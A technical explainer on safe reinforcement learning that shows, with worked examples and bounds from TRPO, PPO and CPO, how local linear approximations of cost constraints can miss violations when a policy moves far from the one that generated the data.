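# How local approximations of safety constraints fail far from the current policy

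## What it means to check a safety constraint locally

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Training changes the agent's behavior to increase the total reward. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. In many of these uses, some behavior is unacceptable however much reward it earns, so safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on the expected total cost.

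Each training update replaces the current policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, with a new one. Before accepting an update, a training method has to check whether the new policy would stay within the cost limit. It rarely computes this exactly and instead uses an approximation built from data that the current policy produced. The approximation is local, meaning that it is accurate for policies that behave much like the current one, but its error can grow quickly as behavior changes. An undetected violation is an update that passes the approximate check but breaks the true constraint.

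### The constrained problem

A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. The standard way to add a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Each step $t$ yields a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, and a policy has an expected total of each:

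$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The problem is then to

$$\text{maximize } J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. In one experiment by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and paid a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe strip narrower than the circle. The limit was 10.

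If the states are few and the rules of the environment are known, linear programming solves this problem exactly, so no local approximation is needed. The problem becomes difficult with large state spaces and unknown environments. A policy's total cost depends on which states it reaches, and a new policy reaches different states from the old one. Suppose a warehouse robot has entered a certain aisle twice in ten thousand trips. Its records contain almost nothing about what happens there, so they are a poor guide to the cost of an update that would send it down that aisle every day. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, includes this difficulty in its problem statement, where the expected cost has to stay under the threshold in the true environment, whose dynamics the learner does not know.

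Running a new policy would show whether it satisfies the safety constraint, but the check is supposed to happen before the policy runs. A faithful simulator helps where one exists, but an optimizer compares a very large number of candidate policies within a single update and cannot run each of them. For this reason, Achiam and colleagues replace the true cost with a surrogate that they can estimate from the current policy's data.

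### Linearization and its remainder

The simplest local approximation is a linearization, which replaces a curved function by its value and slope at one point. For a cost $f$ that depends on a single number $\theta$, with the current policy at $\theta_0$,

$$f(\theta)=\underbrace{f(\theta_0)+f'(\theta_0)(\theta-\theta_0)}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12 f''(\xi)(\theta-\theta_0)^2}_{\text{remainder}},$$

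where $\xi$ is some point between $\theta_0$ and $\theta$. With many weights, the gradient takes the place of the slope and a matrix of second derivatives takes the place of $f''$. The remainder is the approximation error, the true value minus the predicted one. It grows with the square of the step, so that if the curvature stays about the same, a step ten times as long brings an error a hundred times as large.

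If the cost curves upward, the local prediction is too low, and an unsafe update can pass the check. Downward curvature makes the prediction too high, so the check may reject a safe update but won't miss an unsafe one. Upward curvature is common in safety problems because many accidents require several things to go wrong together.

Matching value and slope gives a real but weak guarantee. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the match makes sufficiently small steps reliable but does not establish how small they must be. Setting that limit requires a way to measure the distance between two policies.

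### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two measures recur throughout this subject. For probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same actions, the total variation distance is

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|.$$

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

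$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Its unit is the nat. It has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite when $P$ gives some probability to an action that $Q$ rules out. It is also not symmetric: swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the number. Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. Above 2 nats, the inequality's upper bound exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains the total variation distance, which is always at most 1.

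A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one, by a stated distance, for the surrogate to be relied on. With $\pi_k$ as the current policy and $\delta$ as the radius, Achiam and colleagues write it as

$$\{\pi : \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta\},$$

where the bar stands for an average over the states that the current policy visits. Both they and Schulman and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 nats in their robot experiments, though the two groups take the KL divergence in opposite directions. By Pinsker's inequality, a radius of 0.01 keeps the average total variation distance below about 0.07. At a typical state, then, no event changes its probability by more than about seven percentage points. At a rarely visited state the change can be much larger, since that state hardly affects the average.

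### Two risky actions in a row

Suppose an agent operates industrial equipment and decides twice per episode whether to skip a confirmation step. The hazard occurs only if it skips both confirmations, because either one would catch any mistake. The agent skips each with probability $p$, independently, so the true hazard rate is $p^2$. The limit is 0.02, or two hazards per hundred episodes.

The current policy has $p=0.01$ and a hazard rate of 0.0001, far below the limit. The slope of $p^2$ at that point is $2\times0.01=0.02$. Now an update proposes $p=0.5$, perhaps because skipping saves time and so earns reward. The linear prediction is

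$$0.0001+0.02\times(0.5-0.01)=0.0099.$$

That is about half the limit, and the update passes. The true rate is $0.5^2=0.25$, more than twelve times the limit.

The gap between the two numbers, 0.2401, is exactly $0.49^2$. A technique from Schulman and colleagues' proof explains why, by pairing the old and new policies so that they agree as often as possible. The new policy skips whenever the old one does, and also skips on a further 49 percent of decisions, where the old one confirms. A hazard under the new policy can then arise in three ways: the old policy would also have skipped both times (probability 0.0001), the policies disagree at just one of the two decisions and the old one skips at the other (0.0098), or they disagree at both (0.2401). The linear prediction is the sum of the first two probabilities. It omits every hazard that requires two departures from the old behavior, and these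 make up nearly all the hazards after a large update.

The same calculation for other values of $p$ shows how little the linear check does here without help.

| New $p$ | Predicted hazard rate | True hazard rate | KL divergence from the current policy at the first decision (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.027 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | 0.14 |
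| 0.15 | 0.0029 | 0.0225 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.2500 | 1.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.0199 | 1.0000 | 4.61 |

The linear check cannot reject any policy from this starting point. Even a policy that always skips, which causes the hazard in every episode, passes with a predicted rate of 0.0199.

The last column is what rescues the method. For $p=0.5$ the divergence at the first decision is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx1.61\text{ nats},$$

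or 0.64 nats with the two policies swapped. Either figure is far outside a trust region of 0.01 nats, which would stop this update at about $p=0.027$. There the prediction is still wrong by a factor of nearly two, but both the predicted and the true rate are tiny compared with the limit. The approximation is safe only together with a radius. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for using trust regions when training language models: the region keeps the new policy where the first-order approximation remains valid.

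Limiting the step to a trust region reduces the linear check's error but does not remove it. Suppose a series of small, legitimate updates has brought the policy to $p=0.13$, with a true hazard rate of 0.0169. The slope is now 0.26, and the linear check allows $p$ to rise to about 0.1419, where it predicts a rate of exactly 0.02. The true rate there is 0.0201, so the step causes a very small violation that the check does not detect, even though the step is less than 0.001 nats and well inside the trust region. Determining how large such a violation can become in general requires a worst-case bound on the surrogate.

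The people who run the training choose the radius of 0.01 rather than deriving it from the constraint. In this example, the true rate first reaches the limit at about 0.25 nats from the starting policy, so a radius twenty times larger would also have kept the first update safe. A hazard that rose more steeply would need a smaller radius. Success with a value on simulated robots is no evidence that it will be safe for another hazard.

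### Near in what sense

Distance from the current policy can be measured in several ways, and a guarantee based on one measure need not hold for another. The trust region above limits change in the policy's behavior, meaning its action probabilities in the states it visits.

Distance in weights, unlike distance in action probabilities, depends on how the engineer built the network. Suppose a single weight $w$ sets the skipping probability through the usual S-shaped curve, $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. Moving from $p=0.01$ to $p=0.5$ then means moving $w$ from about −4.6 to 0. If the network multiplied the weight by 100 before using it, the same change in behavior would need a move of only 0.046. The choice between weights and probabilities also affects the prediction. A linearization in $w$ predicts a hazard rate of about 0.001 for this update, a tenth of what the linearization in $p$ predicts, because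 the S-curve adds curvature. Schulman and colleagues show that ordinary policy-gradient training amounts to a limit on distance in weights, which their method replaces with a limit on KL divergence.

A safety check can also be local in the physical state. For example, a model of an aircraft may be accurate near level flight but inaccurate in a steep dive. A gust can carry the aircraft out of the region where the model is accurate even if the controller's policy stays the same, so limiting policy changes does not prevent this failure.

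Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish limits on expected total cost from constraints that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between vehicles or a maximum torque on a robot's joint. A per-step check is local in time if it tests only the immediate result of an action. In the skipping example, such a check would allow the first skip every time, since nothing bad follows from that skip alone, and by the second decision the protection is already gone. A per-step rule prevents this only if it also guards against the intermediate situation, in which one confirmation has already been missed.

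### The current policy and the reference policy

Training on human feedback, the usual way to adapt a language model to people's preferences, involves two baseline policies. The current policy generated the latest batch of responses. The reference policy is a frozen earlier model, typically the supervised fine-tuned one from which this stage of training began, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Most methods subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near the reference policy, and separately limit how far each update moves it from the current policy.

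Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, stress that restraining a policy toward the reference and restraining it toward the current policy serve different purposes. The two are easy to confuse because both restraints often take the form of a KL divergence and writers sometimes call both a "trust region", as He, Qu and colleagues (2026) do in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. In their account, the reference penalty is meant to counter reward hacking, in which a model scores well but performs badly, and the restraint toward the current policy is meant to keep optimization stable. The two regions overlap less as training moves the current policy away from the reference.

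The accuracy of a local approximation depends only on the distance from the current policy, since that is where the value and the slope are computed. In the skipping agent example, suppose the reference policy has $p=0.01$ and the current policy has drifted to $p=0.5$. An update that returns to $p=0.01$ has zero distance from the reference policy. The linear prediction, made from $p=0.5$ where the slope is 1, is $0.25-0.49=-0.24$, an impossible negative hazard rate. The true rate is 0.0001, so the prediction underestimates it by 0.2401, the same error as before. The new policy happens to be safe, but its closeness to the reference did not make the prediction accurate.

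### When the constraint itself is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the cost and its limit capture what people want to prevent. Often they do not, which is a separate fault from approximation error. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which satisfies a limit of 25 on the expected cost, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The policy meets the constraint exactly, with no approximation error, but the average may be the wrong thing to limit if a single bad episode can injure someone. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists both faults for robots. A budget on expected cost does not protect individual runs, and approximation or sampling errors can cause a policy to exceed even that budget.

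Approximation error and a badly chosen cost function need different repairs. A smaller radius or fresher data reduces approximation error but doesn't fix a badly chosen cost. A better cost function can still curve upward away from the current policy, so a local approximation can still underestimate it. One can often tell which fault occurred by running the new policy under supervision and measuring the constrained cost. If the average is clearly above the limit, the approximation failed. The constraint itself was wrong if the average is within the limit but the behavior is still unacceptable.

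## Predicting a new policy's cost from the old policy's data

In the skipped-confirmations example, the true hazard rate was a one-line formula. Real tasks have no such formula, so the training method has to estimate a new policy's cost from recordings of the current policy. The standard surrogate comes from replacing one term in an exact expression for the difference between the two policies' costs.

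### The exact difference in cost

The expression uses the cost advantage. Let $V_C^\pi(s)$ be the total discounted cost that policy $\pi$ incurs on average from state $s$ onward. Let $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$ be the same total when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The cost advantage is $A_C^\pi(s,a)=Q_C^\pi(s,a)-V_C^\pi(s)$. A positive value means the action leads to more cost than the policy's usual behavior in that state. The advantage is zero when averaged over the policy's choices.

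Now run a new policy $\pi'$ and add up the advantages of its actions, still calculated for the old policy $\pi$. On average $A_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals $c_t+\gamma V_C^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_C^\pi(s_t)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tc_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\big(\gamma^{t+1}V_C^\pi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^tV_C^\pi(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

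The first term on the right is $J_C(\pi')$. In the second, every value except the starting state's appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. Both policies start from the same states, so the second term equals $-J_C(\pi)$.

Grouping the steps by state gives the performance difference identity, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho_{\pi'}(s)\,g(s),\qquad g(s)=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_C^\pi(s,a).$$

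Here $\rho_{\pi'}$ is the new policy's state distribution, the discounted share of time it spends in each state, and $g(s)$ is the extra cost of taking one action from the new policy in state $s$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective number of steps, 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. The identity is exact however different the two policies are.

### The surrogate and the term it drops

The trouble is $\rho_{\pi'}$, since nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it runs. The surrogate puts the old policy's state distribution in its place:

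$$L_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\,g(s).$$

Recordings of the old policy are enough to estimate this. The method averages over the recorded states and multiplies each recorded action's advantage by its importance ratio, $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$. The ratio corrects for the new policy's different choice of actions, but nothing corrects for the different states. Subtracting the surrogate from the identity leaves the approximation error:

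$$J_C(\pi')-L_C(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big[\rho_{\pi'}(s)-\rho_\pi(s)\big]\,g(s).$$

The skipping agent illustrates this term. It has two decisions and no discounting, and the update raises the skipping probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The new policy's expected advantage is 0.0049 at the first decision and 0.49 at the second if the agent has already skipped once. The old policy reaches that dangerous state in 1 percent of episodes, so the surrogate adds $0.0049+0.01\times0.49=0.0098$ to the old hazard rate and predicts 0.0099, as the linearization did. But the new policy reaches the state in 50 percent of episodes. The prediction is too low by 0.2401, which is the 0.49 increase in the probability of reaching the state multiplied by the 0.49 increase in hazard per visit.

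The same product explains why the surrogate is accurate for small updates. When the new policy equals the old one, $g(s)$ is zero in every state, so the surrogate's value is correct. Its gradient is also correct there. Differentiating the exact identity by the product rule gives one term for the change in $\rho_{\pi'}$ and one for the change in $g$. The first term is multiplied by $g=0$ and vanishes, and the second is the surrogate's gradient. As the new policy moves away from the old one, both factors of the error grow roughly in proportion to the size of the update, so the error grows roughly with the square of that size.

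### A worst-case bound on the violation

Achiam and colleagues turn the error term into a bound by limiting each factor separately. The total shift in the state distribution is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between the two policies, because one changed action can alter every state that follows it. The other factor is at most $\varepsilon=\max_s|g(s)|$, the largest expected advantage in any state. Together they give

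$$J_C(\pi')\le L_C(\pi')+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\big].$$

Suppose an update satisfies the surrogate constraint $L_C(\pi')\le d$ exactly and stays within an average KL divergence of $\delta$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average total variation distance to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and the true cost obeys

$$J_C(\pi')\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

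The last term is the largest violation that the theory leaves possible. Take $\gamma=0.99$, the usual radius $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, which means that in the worst state the new policy's choice adds one unit of future cost. The permitted excess is

$$\frac{0.1414\times0.99\times1}{0.0001}\approx1{,}400.$$

If each step costs between 0 and 1, however, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100. The bound is fourteen times this maximum, so it rules out no policy. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, $\delta$ would have to be about $5\times10^{-9}$, two million times smaller than the radius in use.

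Assuming $\varepsilon=1$ is not extreme either, because with such costs the advantage could be close to 100 in a state where the new policy's choice leads to permanent danger.

Treating $\varepsilon$ as fixed makes the bound look looser than it is, because $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the policies approach each other. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so only the changes in action probabilities contribute to $g(s)$. Therefore $\varepsilon$ is at most twice the largest total variation distance in any state, times the largest advantage of any single action. Substituting this limit into the bound adds a second factor of distance, which makes the bound second order, like the error itself.

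The gain is insufficient. Suppose that no action has an advantage above 1 and that the policy change stays within the 0.01 radius at every state, not just on average. Then $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.14 and the permitted excess falls to 198, which is still more than 100. Under the same assumptions, a radius of about $5\times10^{-5}$ would guarantee an excess of at most 1. This radius is ten thousand times larger than the one from the fixed-$\varepsilon$ calculation but still two hundred times smaller than the one in use.

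The two groups that proved these bounds did not train with them directly. Schulman and colleagues write that the penalty their theory recommends would make steps very small, and Achiam and colleagues say the same of their guaranteed update. Both replaced the penalty with a fixed trust region, which allows larger steps but no longer guarantees that the error term is small.

### Rarely visited states

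The condition requires the new policy to stay within the radius in every state, but practical methods limit only the average KL divergence, which a rarely visited state hardly affects.

The warehouse robot from the earlier example enters a certain aisle on two trips in ten thousand. Each trip consists of 100 decisions, one of them at the junction where the robot can turn into the aisle. Once inside, it drives fast with probability 0.01, and fast driving there causes a collision. An update raises the probability of turning into the aisle from 0.0002 to 0.17 and the probability of driving fast inside it from 0.01 to 0.99.

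The KL divergence at the junction is 0.99 nats, but the junction is only one decision in a hundred. The divergence in the aisle is 4.5 nats, which adds almost nothing to the average because the old policy is hardly ever there. The average is therefore 0.0099, inside the radius of 0.01. The surrogate predicts 0.0019 collisions per trip, but the true rate is 0.168, about ninety times higher. The limit is 0.02, so this is a large violation inside the trust region that the surrogate fails to detect. The skipping agent, by contrast, was safe at that radius because the radius applied only to its first decision.

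The bound of Achiam and colleagues covers this case, since its $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all states, including the aisle. But taking the maximum also makes the bound hard to use in practice, because nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ from recordings that may hardly contain the worst state.

### Successive versions of the bound

Kakade and Langford's original bound applied only to mixtures, in which the agent follows the old policy with probability $1-\alpha$ and some other policy with probability $\alpha$. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any two policies by replacing $\alpha$ with the largest total variation distance between them in any state. Enforcing a limit in every state is impractical, so their algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), limits the average distance across states, which they call a heuristic approximation. In their experiments, limiting the average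 worked about as well as limiting the maximum.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) then derived a worst-case result for the average itself, and Achiam and colleagues extended that kind of result to costs. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the average distance in terms of the importance ratio $r$, because total variation distance is half the average of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's actions.

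| Bound | Policies covered | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | Mixtures with weight $\alpha$ | $2\gamma\varepsilon\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, with $\varepsilon$ taken for the policy mixed in |
| Schulman and colleagues | Any | $4\gamma A_{\max}\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, with $\alpha$ the largest distance in any state and $A_{\max}$ the largest advantage |
| Achiam and colleagues | Any | $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average distance |
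| Xie and colleagues | Any | $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average of $\lvert r-1\rvert$ |

Xie and colleagues also prove that a limit on total variation distance allows every policy that the corresponding KL limit allows, and possibly others, with a bound at least as tight. This helps someone seeking reward, but for someone enforcing a cost limit it removes only the slack in Pinsker's inequality. The factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, remains in every row.

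*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the maximum over states. Qi and colleagues do too, and they also derive versions for language models in which output length replaces the effective number of steps.

### Clipping in place of a trust region

TRPO's constrained step requires second-order calculations that are expensive for large networks. Its widely used successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), replaces the constraint with a change to the objective. For each recorded action with estimated reward advantage $\hat A$ and importance ratio $r$, PPO maximizes

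$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A\big),$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end, and 0.2 is the usual width. Once a good action's ratio passes 1.2, the objective becomes flat and that action provides no further reason to raise its probability.

PPO's clipping is related to total variation distance, but it doesn't enforce a trust region because it tests one sampled action at a time. Qi and colleagues describe the result as a noisy single-sample estimate of the distance. If an action's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a drop of 19 percentage points, the ratio is 0.808 and PPO doesn't clip it. PPO does clip an action whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, because the ratio is 100, even though the increase is only about one percentage point.

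Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that with three or more actions, keeping the sampled action's ratio in range does not limit the KL divergence. Suppose the old probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the agent sampled the first action. A new policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a ratio of exactly 1 for that action, but the KL divergence from old to new is infinite. Xie and colleagues reply that this is an extreme case with a single data point, and that over a large batch, clipping does aim to limit total variation distance.

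Clipping often fails even to keep ratios within the clipping range. A flat objective stops pushing a ratio outward but does not pull it back, and because all actions share the network's weights, gradients from other actions can push the ratio further out. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, Wang and colleagues found the condition for such a push in 25 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the task. On three simulated robots, more than 30 percent of ratios ended outside the range, and the largest ratio exceeded 4 on every robot task they tested.

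Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured both the average KL divergence and the probability ratios on a simulated humanoid. TRPO kept its average KL divergence near the limit of 0.07, as it is designed to. Well-tuned PPO also kept the average low, but neither method kept the ratios within PPO's clipping range. They point out that PPO's first gradient step is the same as an unclipped one because every ratio starts at 1, so the optimizer and its learning rate largely determine how far the policy moves. Implementation details such as reward scaling and a declining learning rate also changed how the KL divergence developed during training.

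This dependence on such details is especially clear when the network changes. Xie and colleagues recorded the largest batch average of $|r-1|$ during PPO training on six simulated control tasks. With three-layer networks, it stayed near 0.2 on four tasks and reached the thousands on the other two. With seven-layer networks and the same settings, it exceeded 100 and the return was lower on all six tasks.

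Values in the thousands are odd, because the true average of $|r-1|$ is twice the total variation distance and cannot exceed 2. The likely explanation is that PPO trains on the actions in the batch and raises their probabilities enormously, after which the batch no longer represents the old policy's behavior. A distance check on the training batch would then fail along with the surrogate. Xie and colleagues' quadratic penalty on the ratio kept the measured average below 0.2 throughout, but with three-layer networks it achieved lower reward than PPO on three of the six tasks.

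Clipping still helps limit policy changes. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.6 or removed clipping, ratios and KL divergences grew much larger and training failed on all their tasks. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that, although the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, a more general theory guarantees improvement for it. However, that guarantee concerns the quantity being maximized, and enforcing a cost limit requires a numerical bound on how much the cost can rise.

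### How well the surrogate tracks the true return

Comparing the surrogate with what the new policy actually achieves is a more direct test than checking whether the policy stays near the old one, which is only a means to an end. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* for reward, whose surrogate has the same form as the one for cost. They moved the network's weights along the steps proposed by TRPO and PPO, and along random directions, and used a million recorded actions to measure the true reward at each point.

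Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward rose and fell together. Later, with about 2,000 recorded actions per update, as in standard implementations, steps that increased the surrogate often reduced the true reward.

Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the comparison with several orders of magnitude more data. TRPO's surrogate followed the true reward much more closely, which means sampling noise had caused much of its earlier failure. PPO's steps still led to lower true reward. More data can therefore reduce sampling noise without fixing the other source of error.

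Part of the noise comes from the advantages, which are calculated using a second neural network, the critic, that estimates the value of each state. On a simulated walking robot, the critic's predictions were off by about 50 percent on data outside its training set. Methods that enforce a cost limit usually learn a cost critic in the same way, and if costly events are rare, that critic has even fewer examples to learn from.

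Larger steps also risk a sudden drop in return. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) estimated the reward gradient from a million environment steps and plotted the true return along it. In many tasks the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. A2C, an older method without clipping, often stepped over these cliffs, while PPO mostly avoided them. This is the best evidence that limiting policy changes helps even when the limit is imprecise. However, a cliff's apparent steepness depends on the plot's scale, and Sullivan and colleagues had to identify cliffs with a rule of thumb.

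A small change to a policy can sharply change its true reward even where the training loss is smooth. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) studied agents that learn to imitate recorded behavior. Near one trained policy, small changes in the weights altered the true reward at a rate of at least 20,000 per unit of distance, while the training loss was almost linear, with a rate of about 50. The ratio of these rates means little because reward and loss have different units, but good and bad policies lay very close together in a region where the loss was smooth.

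Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured how much a policy's returns vary after a single update. They took a PPO policy for each of four simulated robots, drew 10,000 small batches of data and updated the policy once with each batch. The standard deviation of the resulting returns ranged from about 106 for a four-legged robot to 799 for a two-legged walker. The critic's values predicted the walker's returns poorly, with a correlation of only 0.20. The highest correlation was 0.74, for a running robot.

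### How much the worst case matters

Defenders of local methods can answer that a bound of 1,400 on a quantity that cannot exceed 100 shows how loose the proof is, not what happens in training. The proof multiplies the largest possible shift in visited states by the largest advantage anywhere, as if every deviation led straight to the worst state. Achiam and colleagues call their bound tight, but they mean only that it is exact when the two policies are identical.

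Good evidence supports this reply. TRPO tends to improve reward steadily at radii far larger than the theory supports. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) reports that its theoretical penalty was too conservative in practice and replaces it with an estimate from the data. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) proves that repeated steps on the surrogate become increasingly biased but can still speed up learning if the step size is well below its best value. The extra steps then compensate for the small step size without requiring new data.

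The results above concern reward, where an occasional bad update wastes some time but later updates can recover the loss. When the limit is on cost, a bad update does harm that later updates cannot undo. Some of the practical shortcuts also work poorly for costs. For example, *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* uses the largest reward observed so far in place of the largest possible one, and doing the same for a cost would leave out any accident that has not yet happened.

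Typical errors are also a poor guide to the error of the update a method selects, which can be far larger than that of a random policy at the same distance. An optimizer compares many candidates and keeps one with high reward and a predicted cost under the limit. If risky behavior earns more reward, as skipping confirmations did, the search favors candidates whose cost the surrogate underestimates.

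## Linearized cost constraints in constrained policy optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues built on the surrogate cost, runs this kind of search at every update. An exact search would take too long for a neural network, so CPO simplifies the surrogate problem further and checks the result before accepting it. The check catches only some of the errors this simplification introduces.

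### How CPO computes an update

Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights. CPO linearizes the surrogate reward and the surrogate cost, approximates the KL divergence by a quadratic function, and solves

$$\text{maximize } g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the surrogate reward and the surrogate cost, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current policy's measured cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the policy is safe. The KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and slope are both zero at the current policy. $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives there.

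The solution has the form

$$x=\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

The multiplier $\nu$ converts predicted cost into units of reward, and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. For a single cost constraint, Achiam and colleagues give closed formulas for both, which reduces a problem with thousands of weights to finding two numbers. The matrix $H$ has a row and a column for every weight and is too large to invert, so CPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations.

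The kind of step depends on the estimated distance to the cost limit. In the quadratic approximation, the nearest policy whose predicted cost equals the limit is at a KL divergence of $c^2/(2s)$, where $s=b^{\top}H^{-1}b$.

- If the current policy is under the limit and this distance exceeds $\delta$, every policy in the trust region has an acceptable predicted cost. CPO drops the cost constraint and takes a pure reward step.
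- If the distance is less than $\delta$, the predicted limit cuts through the trust region, and CPO balances reward against cost with the formula above.
- If the current policy is over the limit and the distance exceeds $\delta$, no policy in the trust region has an acceptable predicted cost. CPO takes a recovery step, $x=-\sqrt{2\delta/s}\,H^{-1}b$, which ignores reward and spends the whole KL allowance on lowering the predicted cost.

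The formula can greatly overestimate the distance to the limit. In the example of the agent that skips confirmations, one weight sets the skipping probability through the S-shaped curve. At $p=0.01$, the formula puts the limit 50 nats away, but the true hazard rate reaches it at about 0.25 nats. With a radius of 0.01 nats, the error is harmless because CPO could safely ignore the cost anyway. With a radius of 1 nat, CPO could raise the skipping probability to about 0.36, where the true hazard rate is 0.13, more than six times the limit of 0.02.

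### What the line search tests

CPO checks the computed step with a backtracking line search. The search starts with the full step, estimates the surrogate cost and the average KL divergence from the recorded batch, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. The batch comes from the current policy, so the new policy never runs during this test. Its true cost can be measured only after the update, when it is run to collect the next batch.

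The skipping agent at $p=0.13$ is slightly under the limit. The linearized problem allows a step to $p=0.1424$, where it predicts a rate of exactly 0.0200. The surrogate, which is not linear in the weight, gives 0.0201 there, so the line search rejects the step. Shortening the step by 5 percent leads to $p=0.1418$, where the surrogate is just under 0.0200. CPO accepts this update, although the true rate is 0.0201, because the line search corrects the error from linearizing the surrogate but not the surrogate's own error.

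*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. The surrogate and the learned cost critic are two more sources.

| Approximation | Error it adds | Does the line search catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate cost | Uses the states that the old policy visits | No, it tests the surrogate |
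| Linearized surrogate | Ignores the surrogate's curvature in the weights | Yes |
| Quadratic KL divergence | Misjudges the size of the policy change | Yes, for the average over the batch |
| Finite batch | Misjudges the current cost and its gradient | No, it uses the same batch |
| Learned cost critic | Gives wrong cost advantages | No, it uses the same advantages |
| Conjugate gradient method | Gives a step of the wrong length or direction | Partly, since it can correct only the length |

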